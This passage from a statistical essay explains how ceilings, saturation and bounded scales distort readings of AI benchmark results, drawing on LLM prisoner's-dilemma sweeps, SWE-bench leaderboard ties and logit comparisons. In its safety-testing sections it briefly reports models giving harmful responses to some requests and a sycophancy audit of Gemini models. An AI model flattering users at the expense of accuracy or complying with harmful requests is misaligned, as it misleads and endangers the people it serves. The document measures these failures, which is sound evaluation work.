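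Changing the payoffs moved the flat stretch. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 points to 5 lowered the break-even similarity to 20%. At this reward and at a larger one, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10–30%. Under those payoffs, a sweep that started at 40% would have produced a flat line at the top, and a reader could have concluded that similarity made no difference.

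GPT 5.4 mini's flat line at zero is easier to interpret. Six of the other models went from 0% to 100% in the same game, so the index and the range of similarity levels don't explain the flat line. GPT 5.4 mini doesn't simply ignore the sentence about similarity either, because its choices varied with similarity in the stag hunt, a game where cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. In the dilemma, at 100% similarity, it wrote that both players would recognise defection as the better choice and defect. The sweep therefore supports the conclusion that stated similarity doesn't make this model cooperate in this dilemma. It can't exclude a small shift in the model's inclination, because ten samples without cooperation at any one level are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, although all 110 samples together put the average rate below about 3%.

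A floor can also depend on the wording. When Kundu and colleagues described the agents as X% "different" instead of "similar", Claude Haiku 4.5 defected at every level. When they named a benchmark as the source of the similarity score, the model's cooperation rose steadily and was generally high from 60% upward. The same model therefore produced a hump, a floor and a rising curve in the same game.

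### Cooperation as payoffs are rescaled

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes the units but not the incentives, so standard game theory predicts that cooperation will stay flat across a sweep of payoff scales. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. The study first appeared in January 2026, and its current version uses data from August and September. Five models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, at ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000 and in five languages. A line in the prompt told each player that it was cooperative or selfish. This produced 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

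| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 |

The highest and lowest of ten averages will differ by chance even if the setting has no effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among whole games 2,000 times to estimate the gap expected by chance. Every model's real gap was significantly larger (p ≤ 0.0025), so rescaling did change behaviour. No model's average stayed at the top or bottom of the index at every scale, so the index had room to move in both directions. The largest changes occurred at or below the original scale. This fits with the similarity experiments, where Kundu and colleagues only scaled payoffs up, by 3 and by 10, and saw no qualitative change.

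An average in the middle of the range can combine one group near the floor with another near the ceiling. Qwen's overall cooperation rate was 48% at the smallest scale, where players told they were cooperative cooperated about 3% of the time and those told they were selfish about 93%. At the largest scale, the two groups' rates were 13% and 69%. The first group's 10-point rise offset part of the second group's 24-point fall, so the overall rate fell only to 41%.

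Grok's cooperation rate in English rose from 0.14 at the smallest scale to 1.00 at a scale of 10, fell to 0.72 at 100, and returned to 1.00 at 1,000. A sweep that stopped at 10 would have looked like a steady approach to the maximum. The curve with a free limit can only rise or level off, so a tester should check for reversals like this one before fitting it.

### Models that cooperate whatever the context

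In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026), Gao and Raffo had five small open models play 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 rounds in which the prompt said that the partner would change between rounds. Several models cooperated close to 100% of the time in both conditions. In the earlier experiment that Gao and Raffo used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones.

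Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, both with a fixed partner and with changing partners. Falcon 7B's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Gemma 7B's fell from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi Mini rising from 28% to 50%. Gao and Raffo suggest that several models have a strong default tendency to cooperate, which persists when the context changes.

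For Qwen, the data can't show whether the tendency stayed the same or weakened but stayed strong enough to keep the score at 100%. Suppose its true cooperation rate with a fixed partner was 0.999. A fall as large as the human one, measured in logits, would lower it to 0.997. If rounds were independent, a model with that rate would still complete 100 rounds without defecting 73% of the time. Qwen could therefore have reacted to changing partners as strongly as people did, measured in logits, and still have scored 100%.

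The score may not reflect cooperation. In the published prompt, cooperating is option B, for blue, and is listed first. A model that always answers "B", or always picks the first option, would score 100% without considering the payoffs. Swapping the labels and their order would test this. Phi's 22-point change suggests that the index can vary with the condition, but the cause of the change is uncertain because the opponent in the changing-partner condition also had no memory of earlier rounds.

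### Upper limits over training compute and interaction time

Sweeps over resources usually cover more settings, and analysts often fit curves with a free upper limit to them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates the benchmark scores of thousands of models to the amount of computation used in their initial training. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, with a free lower limit y₀ and a free height L, so the upper limit is y₀ + L. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the curve is at 0.83 for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and at 0.54 for the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. A developer could expect to attain these scores with that much compute, but the upper limits may be higher.

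Zhang and colleagues checked the curves by fitting them to one period's models and testing them on the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within about 2 points of the intended 98%. On MATH, newer models exceeded the old curve too often, and the curve kept moving up. An upper limit fitted to the earlier MATH scores would have reflected the training methods of that time rather than a ceiling in the test. Even the four stable results are weak evidence about the limits themselves, because the check covered only the range of compute that both periods shared.

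For interaction time, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and recorded the best score so far. They fitted

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

which is the same curve as before with the logarithm of time as the setting and S_max as the upper limit. It matched the averages very closely, and a fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within 1 point on average. Zhu and colleagues interpret S_max as the score attainable under the conditions they fitted, not necessarily an absolute bound.

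The limit also depends on the choice of curve. In their comparison, two other S-shaped curves, the log-Gompertz and the Weibull, fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39. Each curve has three unknowns, so a model's scores at 2, 4 and 8 hours are enough to determine it. Solving the equations for two of the models gives these limits, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.1 |
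|---|---|---|
| Score at 2, 4 and 8 hours | 39.0, 45.7, 49.8 | 26.0, 30.4, 34.9 |
| Score at 12 hours | 51.3 | 37.4 |
| Limit, Weibull | 52 | 51 |
| Limit, log-sigmoid | 54 | 66 |
| Limit, log-Gompertz | 55 | 99 |

All three curves predict GLM-5.1's scores at 6, 10 and 12 hours to within 0.2 points, but their limits range from 51 to 99. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from 2 to 4 hours and 4.1 when it doubled again, so its gains per doubling had begun to shrink. GLM-5.1 gained 4.4 and then 4.5 points over the same doublings. When the gains haven't begun to shrink, the data contain almost no information about the limit, even if the curve accurately predicts scores for the next few hours.

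### Safeguards for reading a flat line

A second measure without a cap helps when the score is flat at the top. In the pricing experiments, the price index keeps changing where the profit index has levelled off. For an agent that passes every run, the tester could record how long each run takes. For one that always cooperates, the tester could raise the reward for defecting until the agent defects, and record that reward.

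Varying the difficulty as well as the treatment shows whether an effect has disappeared or is only hidden by a ceiling. At 100% similarity, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma all cooperated every time in the two-player dilemma. Kundu and colleagues also had them play a harder three-player version, in which each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. Gemini still cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upward, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, a difference that the two-player scores had hidden. On scored tasks, moving the pass mark can also reveal such differences. If a treatment has a clear effect in hard conditions but none in easy ones, a ceiling probably hid the effect in the easy ones. A treatment with no effect at any difficulty is probably ineffective.

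The steps between settings also need to be small near the bend. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched sharply from defecting to cooperating, so steps of 10 percentage points left few or no scores on the rising part of the curve. Extra settings around the switch would improve the estimate of its steepness, and settings well beyond the bend would improve the estimate of the limit.

### A plateau may be the agent's own limit

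The main objection to reading a plateau as a ceiling effect is that the agent may be unable to do better, and the curve can't show whether this is so. A fitted limit of 0.90 could come from an agent that fails a tenth of the tasks however long it works, or from a grader that rejects a tenth of the correct runs. More settings and runs would make the estimate of the limit more precise but wouldn't show its cause.

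The task can impose a limit too. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that every generative task has a level of reliability that no model can exceed. This limit equals the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. If the instructions leave out a detail that the right answer depends on, even an ideal model has to guess. More context can raise the limit, but some of the uncertainty is a matter of taste and will remain. The limit is the same for every model given the same input, so the theorem can't show that a plateau belongs to one agent. It does suggest also sweeping the amount of relevant information in the prompt. If the plateau rises as the tester adds information, missing context was at least part of the cause.

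A positive control answers the objection. This is a setting already known to produce more of the behaviour, which the tester runs through the same tasks and grader. Suppose an agent levels off at 0.90 and known correct solutions score 0.99. The test can then register better work than the agent's, so most of the shortfall comes from the agent. If the correct solutions also score 0.90, the shortfall comes from the test. Benchmark auditors use this kind of control when they run reference solutions through the grader, and METR did so when it showed maintainers the human-written patches.

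Running the same agent in a better setup can partly test whether its score has reached a ceiling. On 17 of the *EdgeBench* tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run. When Zhu and colleagues instead gave it six separate 2-hour attempts and kept the best result, it scored 36.1. The tasks and graders were the same, so 36.1 can't be the highest score the test allows. The comparison doesn't show how far above 43.0 that limit is.

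A positive control has to work on the agent being tested, and telling a model "You are cooperative" may not raise its cooperation. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Qwen and Grok cooperated less with that line than with "You are selfish" at every payoff scale, and all five models did so at the two smallest scales. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, and Han and colleagues think Qwen and Grok may have taken cooperation to mean helping the interrogator. A safer control would change the payoffs so that cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. For a model that always cooperates, the control has to encourage defection instead, for instance with a very large reward.

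Testers also need a negative control, a setting that should make no difference. Kundu and colleagues told models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses, which makes it worthless as evidence about the other agent. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise, but cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Their rising curves in the main sweep may therefore partly reflect a response to the word "similar" and a high number.

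## The view that saturation is a loss of separation between agents

Some benchmark researchers consider a leaderboard saturated once its scores no longer separate the best agents, whether those agents score 99% or 60%. People consult a leaderboard mainly to choose between agents, so on this view a reader should compare the agent at 0.91 with its rivals rather than with the maximum score of 1. Intervals and sweeps help a tester judge how far a score can still rise, which these researchers think is the wrong thing to look for on a leaderboard.

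Akhtar and colleagues have developed this view most fully. They call a tie among the top models saturation if the scores are close to the ceiling, and stagnation if they are not. They decided against judging saturation by human performance because human baselines are often missing or unreliable, and models that all beat humans may still differ from one another.

### How the saturation index works

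The index needs only the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of test questions n. The first step replaces n with a smaller effective sample size, n_eff = n^0.5. The second calculates the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff).

The third divides the gap by this error, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the last converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, S = exp(−R²). S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values of 0.9 or more very high.

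The first step uses the square root of n, so a test of 500 tasks counts as about 22. This adjustment doesn't come from sampling theory. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n, the largest would have such small standard errors that they would look unsaturated at almost any score.

This choice can decide the verdict. Suppose the best model solves 80.0% of 500 tasks and the fifth-best solves 76.4%.

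| | Effective size √n | Full size n |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the gap | 12.3 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.29 | 1.38 |
| S | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

A benchmark whose saturation is rated "Low" can still fail to separate its leading models. Akhtar and colleagues treat models as statistically alike when R is at most 1.96, and the two models here have an R of 1.38. A gap exactly at the limit would give an S of 0.02, and S reaches 0.7 only when the gap is smaller than 0.6 standard errors. S therefore measures how tightly the leaders cluster.

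Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their own results depend on these settings:

| Change to the index | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| Third-best model instead of fifth-best | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Test size ignored (n_eff = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full test size (n_eff = n) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

Using the full test size hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 11 of the 60 keep the same label. Most of the others move to a neighbouring label, although the example above moves three steps. The index is much better for ranking benchmarks by how crowded they are at the top than for counting how many are saturated.

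### What did and did not predict saturation

With the standard settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone had a modest effect. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

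The effect of test size is partly built into the formula. If the example test had 50,000 tasks and the same scores, S would fall from 0.92 to 0.43. A larger test does separate models better, so the effect is real, but it would appear even if large and small benchmarks had identical scores.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Open-ended and multiple-choice benchmarks had similar levels of saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citation counts were not significantly associated with saturation after adjusting for age. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of similar age.

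Akhtar and colleagues also reject the idea that keeping the test questions private prevents saturation. Their evidence is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A 95% Wilson interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would be at least 49 percentage points wide, however many of the four were saturated.

### Why a tie does not locate the ceiling

S uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so it can't show where the ceiling is. The formula also treats the two ends of the scale alike. If the best model solved 23.6% of the 500 tasks and the fifth-best solved 20.0%, S would again be 0.92, even though the best model had failed more than three-quarters of the tasks.

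A new kind of model may break a tie between low-scoring agents. Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example in their conference slides. But a reader who sees only a high value of S can't tell whether it came before or after such a breakthrough.

Majumdar used the index to compare types of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were highly saturated even though their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar thinks the pattern in writing reflects matters of taste that no model can resolve. Inconsistent grading or a shared weakness of current models could also produce it.

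The index also depends on how the benchmark scores each run. Dong and colleagues calculated a version of the index that compares models task by task. For the same ALE-Bench runs, this version was 1.00 when the pass mark was the median human's score, and 0.03 when runs also earned credit for exceeding that score.

### Tiers instead of ranks

Researchers can also test separation directly if a leaderboard publishes each agent's result on each task. Dong and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and OSWorld-Verified (tasks on a graphical desktop). Working down the ranking, they put each agent in the current tier unless it was significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it started a new tier.

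The leader is the agent that scored best, so its score probably includes some luck, and ordinary tests against it would find too many differences. Dong and colleagues therefore tested all pairs at once. They shuffled the agents' labels within each task to learn how large the biggest difference would be by chance, and accepted only observed differences that were large compared with that. In simulations with ten equally good agents, the method wrongly separated them 3–6% of the time, compared with 11–24% for a simpler correction.

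The top ten agents formed a single tier on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, where seven of the ten had results for each task, there were two tiers. No neighbouring pair differed significantly on any of the three benchmarks. The current top ten on SWE-bench Verified span 3.6 points, whereas the top ten in September 2024 spanned 19.2 points and three tiers.

These ties don't show that the agents are equally good. On SWE-bench Verified, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbouring agents was 1.4 points, and the test would usually have missed a real difference that small. The single tier is also unstable, since 59% of random resamples of the tasks produced two tiers.

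Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the same leaderboard and found that the leading agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. The top two agents each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, and 378 of those are the same. There are 285 tasks that all of the top ten solve and 51 that none of them solves, so only the other 164 can affect how the ten rank.

Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents using McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that exactly one of the pair solved. Neighbours in the top thirty typically had 61 such tasks, but their totals typically differed by one. With that many, a gap has to be about 3 points to be significant, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On a larger set of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, where the agents' scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs did.

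"Converged" describes the scores fairly but overstates how similar the agents are. In a typical pair of leading agents, the stronger one solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. Liu and colleagues compare this with the 77.4% expected if successes fell on tasks at random. That baseline is easy to exceed, because agents tend to solve the same tasks whenever some are easier than others. The remaining 6.5% is about 25 tasks that only the weaker agent solved, many more than the usual difference in total tasks solved between agents ranked next to each other.

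Dropping the tasks on which the leaders all agree doesn't make the agents easier to separate. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that still divided the top twenty, the spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but no neighbouring agents became separable, because McNemar's test had already ignored the dropped tasks. Separating a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. If new tasks favoured one agent in 60% of the disagreements, about 900 would be enough.

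The number of agents tied for the lead depends heavily on the method:

| Method, applied to the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified | Agents in the first tier |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, no correction for multiple tests | 8 |
| Liu and colleagues, with correction | 19 |
| Dong and colleagues, all pairs tested at once | 23 |
| Dong and colleagues, same method with stricter grading | 5 |

Anyone who publishes a tier therefore needs to state its rule beside it. Tier membership also isn't transitive. The first agent may be indistinguishable from the fifth, and the fifth from the twelfth, even though the first is clearly better than the twelfth.

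### What stricter tests change

The last row of the table uses extra tests from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to strengthen SWE-bench Verified in two stages. The first stage added tests for code that a fix affects but the old tests never ran. In the second, the models invented wrong fixes that passed all the existing tests and then wrote new tests to catch them. For example, one task requires the agent to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

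The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top thirty agents, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. In a manual check, Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks where the new tests required patches to match details of the reference solution, and they repaired those tests. These tasks still account for 501 of the rejections, nearly a quarter, so the total depends a good deal on how well the repairs worked.

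Dong and colleagues used the results to measure how much grading errors disturb the ranking. The stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing patches, with a median of 17.7%. Sampling noise explains part of that range, but a real spread of about 2 points remains. Neighbours on the leaderboard are typically 0.2–0.4 points apart, so differences in how leniently the tests treated each agent are large enough to make the ranking unreliable.

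Yu and colleagues take the reshuffled leaderboard as a sign that the old ranking misrepresented the agents' abilities. Dong and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the changes between neighbouring agents, whose order was mostly noise both before and after the correction. The stricter tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed, but deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8. However, the leading group shrank from 23 agents to five, so the grader evidently caused some of the original tie at the top. Better grading could partly undo that tie without any new tasks.

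### Whether the SWE-bench tie was a ceiling

Dong and colleagues argue that the tie at 76–80% was not a ceiling, since the top ten agents together solve 91% of the tasks. But a single agent might not be able to score 91%, because the combined figure counts a task as solved if any of the ten agents solves it.

Suppose the tests accept any correct patch on 60% of the tasks and no patch on 10%. On the other 30%, they require a detail that the task description doesn't specify, and a correct patch happens to match it 60% of the time. A perfect agent would then score 78% on average. Ten perfect agents guessing independently would together solve about 90%, even though none of them could improve its expected score. The combined figure also counts a task as solved if just one of the ten agents passes with a wrong patch. For both reasons, it is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it looks.

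Later scores are better evidence. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June, both averaged over five trials. Mythos 5 must have passed, on average, at least 28 of the 51 tasks that every one of Liu and colleagues' top ten failed. The index clearly had room above 80%, so the tie was stagnation. It is less certain how much of the later rise reflects better programming, because OpenAI found that leading models could recall some of the original fixes.

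The newer scores also show a weakness in tests of separation, which can only be as current as the list of agents. Liu and colleagues report that the leaderboard's entries date from 2023 to 2025. Its top ten were therefore no longer the best agents when the two papers analysed them in 2026, and the tie gave little information about the newest models.

Anthropic's June comparison gives scores for five models: 95.5% for Mythos 5, 95% for Claude Fable 5, 93.9% for Mythos Preview, 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By Akhtar and colleagues' formula, S for these five is 0.08, which counts as low saturation. If the formula compares the first model with the third instead of the fifth, S is 0.94. But the top three all come from one company, and Fable 5's result differs from Mythos 5's because Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to Opus 4.8. Their similar scores are therefore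 poor evidence that the benchmark is saturated for the whole field.

Even so, real saturation is much more plausible at 95% than it was at 80%. Epoch AI's guide *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "flawed" and puts the share of faulty tasks at 5–10%. If no agent could pass those tasks, the highest reachable score would be 90–95%, which is about where the top three are.

AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified*, an entry in a Stanford database of benchmark results, nevertheless lists the benchmark's saturation status as "No". That is reasonable for the 134 agents in the database, because Liu and colleagues found that 94% of the tasks still distinguish between agents in a group of that size, compared with 33% for the top ten. A benchmark can stop being useful for ranking the leaders and still separate strong agents from mediocre ones.

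### When a tie near the top is good news

People who care about absolute levels reply that separation matters only to someone choosing between agents. If a test is valid and every agent passes nearly all of it, the most likely explanation is that they can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation is neutral in itself and becomes a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery. Models may well have mastered the tasks in the mathematics benchmarks with near-perfect scores in Majumdar's comparison.

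The reply is especially strong for safety tests, where developers hope that every model will reach the top. In its April system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic gives the share of harmless responses to difficult harmful requests. Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.27% and Claude Opus 4.6 99.19%, with margins of about 0.1 points. The test can't rank the three models with any confidence, but it does show that each gave a harmful response to fewer than 1 in 100 of these requests, which a company deciding whether to use any of them would want to know.

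A tie supports that conclusion only for the kinds of request in the test. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 tied at 99% on Anthropic's difficult set of harmful requests because it didn't cover illegal and controlled substances, the topic on which they differed most. The standard set included that topic as a new category, and Mythos Preview responded inappropriately to more than 25% of the requests in it, compared with fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6.

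## How a bounded scale shrinks or enlarges effects

One point near the end of a bounded scale usually reflects a larger change in the latent quantity, such as how firmly a model refuses, than one point in the middle. Models that tie at 99% can therefore still differ in how firmly they refuse. Equal differences in score correspond to equal numbers of runs, but they correspond to equal changes in the latent quantity only if the score is linear in that quantity. The logistic curve isn't linear, and its slope determines how far a given change in the latent quantity moves the score.

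### The slope of the logistic curve

Differentiating the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), gives

dp/dx = [1/(1 + e^(−x))] × [e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))] = p(1 − p).

The slope is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.02 at 98%. A small change in the latent quantity therefore moves the score about 13 times as far at 50% as at 98%.

For a larger shift in the logit, the slope changes along the way, so the new score has to be calculated from the odds, p/(1 − p). Adding 0.75 to the logit multiplies the odds by e^0.75, or 2.12. An agent at 50% has odds of 1, which become 2.12, a score of 68%. An agent at 90% goes from odds of 9 to 19, a score of 95%, and an agent at 98% goes from odds of 49 to 104, a score of 99%.

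| Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 17.9 | 115 |
| 90% | 95% | 5.0 | 430 |
| 98% | 99% | 1.0 | 2,090 |

The last column shows roughly how many independent runs are needed in each condition, with and without the treatment, for an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. A tester with 200 runs per condition would probably detect the shift in the first agent and miss the same shift in the third.

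### Points, ratios, odds ratios and logits

Researchers can report a change in a pass rate in several ways, and each answers a different question.

| Measure | 50% to 68% | 98% to 99% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 18 | 1 | How many more runs in 100 pass? |
| Ratio of passes | 1.36 | 1.01 | How many times as many runs pass? |
| Ratio of failures | 0.64 | 0.50 | What share of the failures remains? |
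| Odds ratio | 2.1 | 2.0 | By what factor did the odds of passing change? |
| Difference in logits | 0.75 | 0.70 | How far did the latent quantity move, if the curve is logistic? |

The first change is 18 times as large as the second when measured in points, but smaller when measured by the ratio of failures. Points suit a user who loses something with every failed run, while the ratio of failures suits an engineer who wants to know how much of a problem a fix removed. Odds ratios and logit differences suit comparisons between agents at different levels, provided the logistic curve is roughly right. Both carry the same information, because the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

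The ratio of pass rates and the ratio of failure rates can give opposite impressions of the same result. A rise in the pass rate from 98% to 99% increases passes by about 1% but halves failures. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting failures instead of passes only inverts it, from about 2 to about 1/2. But readers easily mistake an odds ratio for "times as likely". When the pass rate rises from 50% to 68%, the odds ratio is 2.1, although a pass is only 1.36 times as likely.

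### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a safety prompt raises a weak model's rate of harmless responses from 50% to 68% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%. The weak model gains more than three times as many percentage points, but both models gain about 0.75 logits. If the prompt had instead added 5 points to each model's rate, the strong model would still have gained 0.75 logits, but the weak one only 0.20. Two factors interact statistically when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, so whether the prompt and the model interact here depends on the scale used.

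Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem with an invented memory experiment. People in two conditions try to recall something after 5 seconds and after 20, and recall falls further in one condition. Loftus drew four curves that could link the quality of the stored information to the chance of recall. With the same recall data, forgetting was faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and faster in the other condition under the fourth.

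Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. If a prompt raises one model from 60% to 70% and lowers another from 90% to 85%, no such change can turn the fall into a rise. Loftus called these crossover interactions, and later authors call the others removable. *Buy three but get only two* adds a quick check for experiments with two factors at two levels each. Such an experiment has three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction, and the smallest is always uninterpretable. In the safety-prompt example, the models differ by 33.5 points on average, and the prompt adds an average of 11.5. The interaction is half the difference between the prompt's two gains, or 6.5 points. It is the smallest of the three effects, so it could be a product of the scale.

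Knowing something about the curve's shape makes more results interpretable. A curve that flattens steadily, as the logistic does above 50%, compresses gains near the top. If a prompt takes a weak model from 60% to 65% and a strong one from 85% to 95%, compression can't explain the strong model's larger gain, so it is safe to conclude that the prompt helps strong models more. If the weak model had gained more, the result would be ambiguous, because compression could explain the difference.

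A design with three levels of each factor allows a further test, which Loftus took from work by Krantz and Tversky. These are Loftus's invented scores, relabelled as three models under three prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Middle model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Weak model | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

If models and prompts don't interact, each latent level is the sum of a model part and a prompt part. The strong model with B beats the middle model with C (0.70 against 0.65), and the middle model with A beats the weak model with B (0.45 against 0.35). Adding the two inequalities cancels the middle model and prompt B, so the strong model with A must beat the weak model with C, and it does (0.50 against 0.40). If the weak model had scored 0.55 with C, the scores would have failed this test, and no change of scale could have removed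 the interaction. Real scores are noisy, so a small violation may be chance. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) develops a statistical test for removable interactions.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, treat ceiling effects as one case of this wider problem. They borrow an example from Loftus that has no ceiling. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. They also checked citations, textbooks and a year of articles in one journal, and questioned students and faculty. They found that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of the point 33 years after Loftus made it.

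Loftus's argument assumes that a response probability matters only for what it indicates about something else, which isn't always true for AI agents. For a company that counts harmful responses, the safety prompt prevents 18 in 100 from the weak model and 5 in 100 from the strong one, whatever the shape of the curve. The company can therefore say that the prompt prevents more failures in weak models, but it would need an assumption about the scale to say that weak models respond more strongly to the prompt. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* warns that psychological theories often predict an interaction without specifying such assumptions, so researchers may reliably get the wrong answer to their question.

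An audit of Google's Gemini models has the same ambiguity in real data. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight model variants for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. A response passed if it refused the request or corrected the user's false premise. A short instruction to put truth above agreement raised the pass rate in six of seven kinds of prompt. Five of the seven are enough to show the pattern:

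| Kind of prompt | Pass rate without | Pass rate with | Gain in points | Failures removed | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands for praise | 57.5% | 99.75% | 42.3 | 99% | 5.7 |
| Unethical proposals | 84.9% | 100% | 15.1 | 100% | undefined |
| False assumptions | 93.9% | 99.79% | 5.9 | 97% | 3.4 |
| Seeking validation | 96.7% | 99.81% | 3.1 | 94% | 2.9 |
| Approval of past misdeeds | 100% | 100% | 0 | none to remove | undefined |

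The instruction worked 14 times as well on demands for praise as on requests for validation when measured in points, twice as well in logits, and about equally well by the share of failures removed. The logits are also sensitive to individual failures. Each pass rate just short of 100% is consistent with a single failure in 400 to 530 responses, and one more failure would cut the gain by 0.7. The last row can't show whether the instruction works on that kind of prompt, because there were no failures to prevent.

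### How small differences become large ones

Some common ways of reporting results make an effect look bigger near a bound. A rise from 98% to 99% is a change of one point, but it can also be reported as halving the failures. The standardised effect, which researchers use to compare results across tests, is the difference divided by the standard deviation. For a single pass-or-fail run with pass rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a one-point difference is 0.02 standard deviations around a score of 50% and 0.08 around 98.5%.

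Standardising doesn't restore the latent effect either. The logit shift of 0.75 equals 0.37 standard deviations when the starting score is 50%, 0.19 when it is 90% and 0.09 when it is 98%. The standardised effect still shrinks near the top of the scale, though by less than the difference in percentage points.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built *Bloom*, a tool from Anthropic that writes test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and has a language model rate how strongly the behaviour appears in each run, from 1 to 10. When they ran each of 50 scenarios five times, the ratings varied little in scenarios with very low or very high averages and a lot in those between. As with narrow confidence intervals near the top, some of that consistency comes from the scale itself, because ratings that average close to 1 or 10 have little room to vary.

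Compounding enlarges differences between agents. If a job has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, an agent with a success rate of 0.99 per step completes 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its jobs. An agent with a rate of 0.999 completes about 90%. A gap of 0.9 percentage points per step becomes a gap of 54 points per job, which a customer who buys finished jobs will notice.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If the first agent instead failed every step in 1% of jobs and never failed in the others, its success rate per step would still be 0.99, but it would complete 99% of its jobs. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes also do better than the formula predicts. A buyer therefore can't predict from a per-step score alone how many long jobs will succeed.

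### The dispute over emergent abilities

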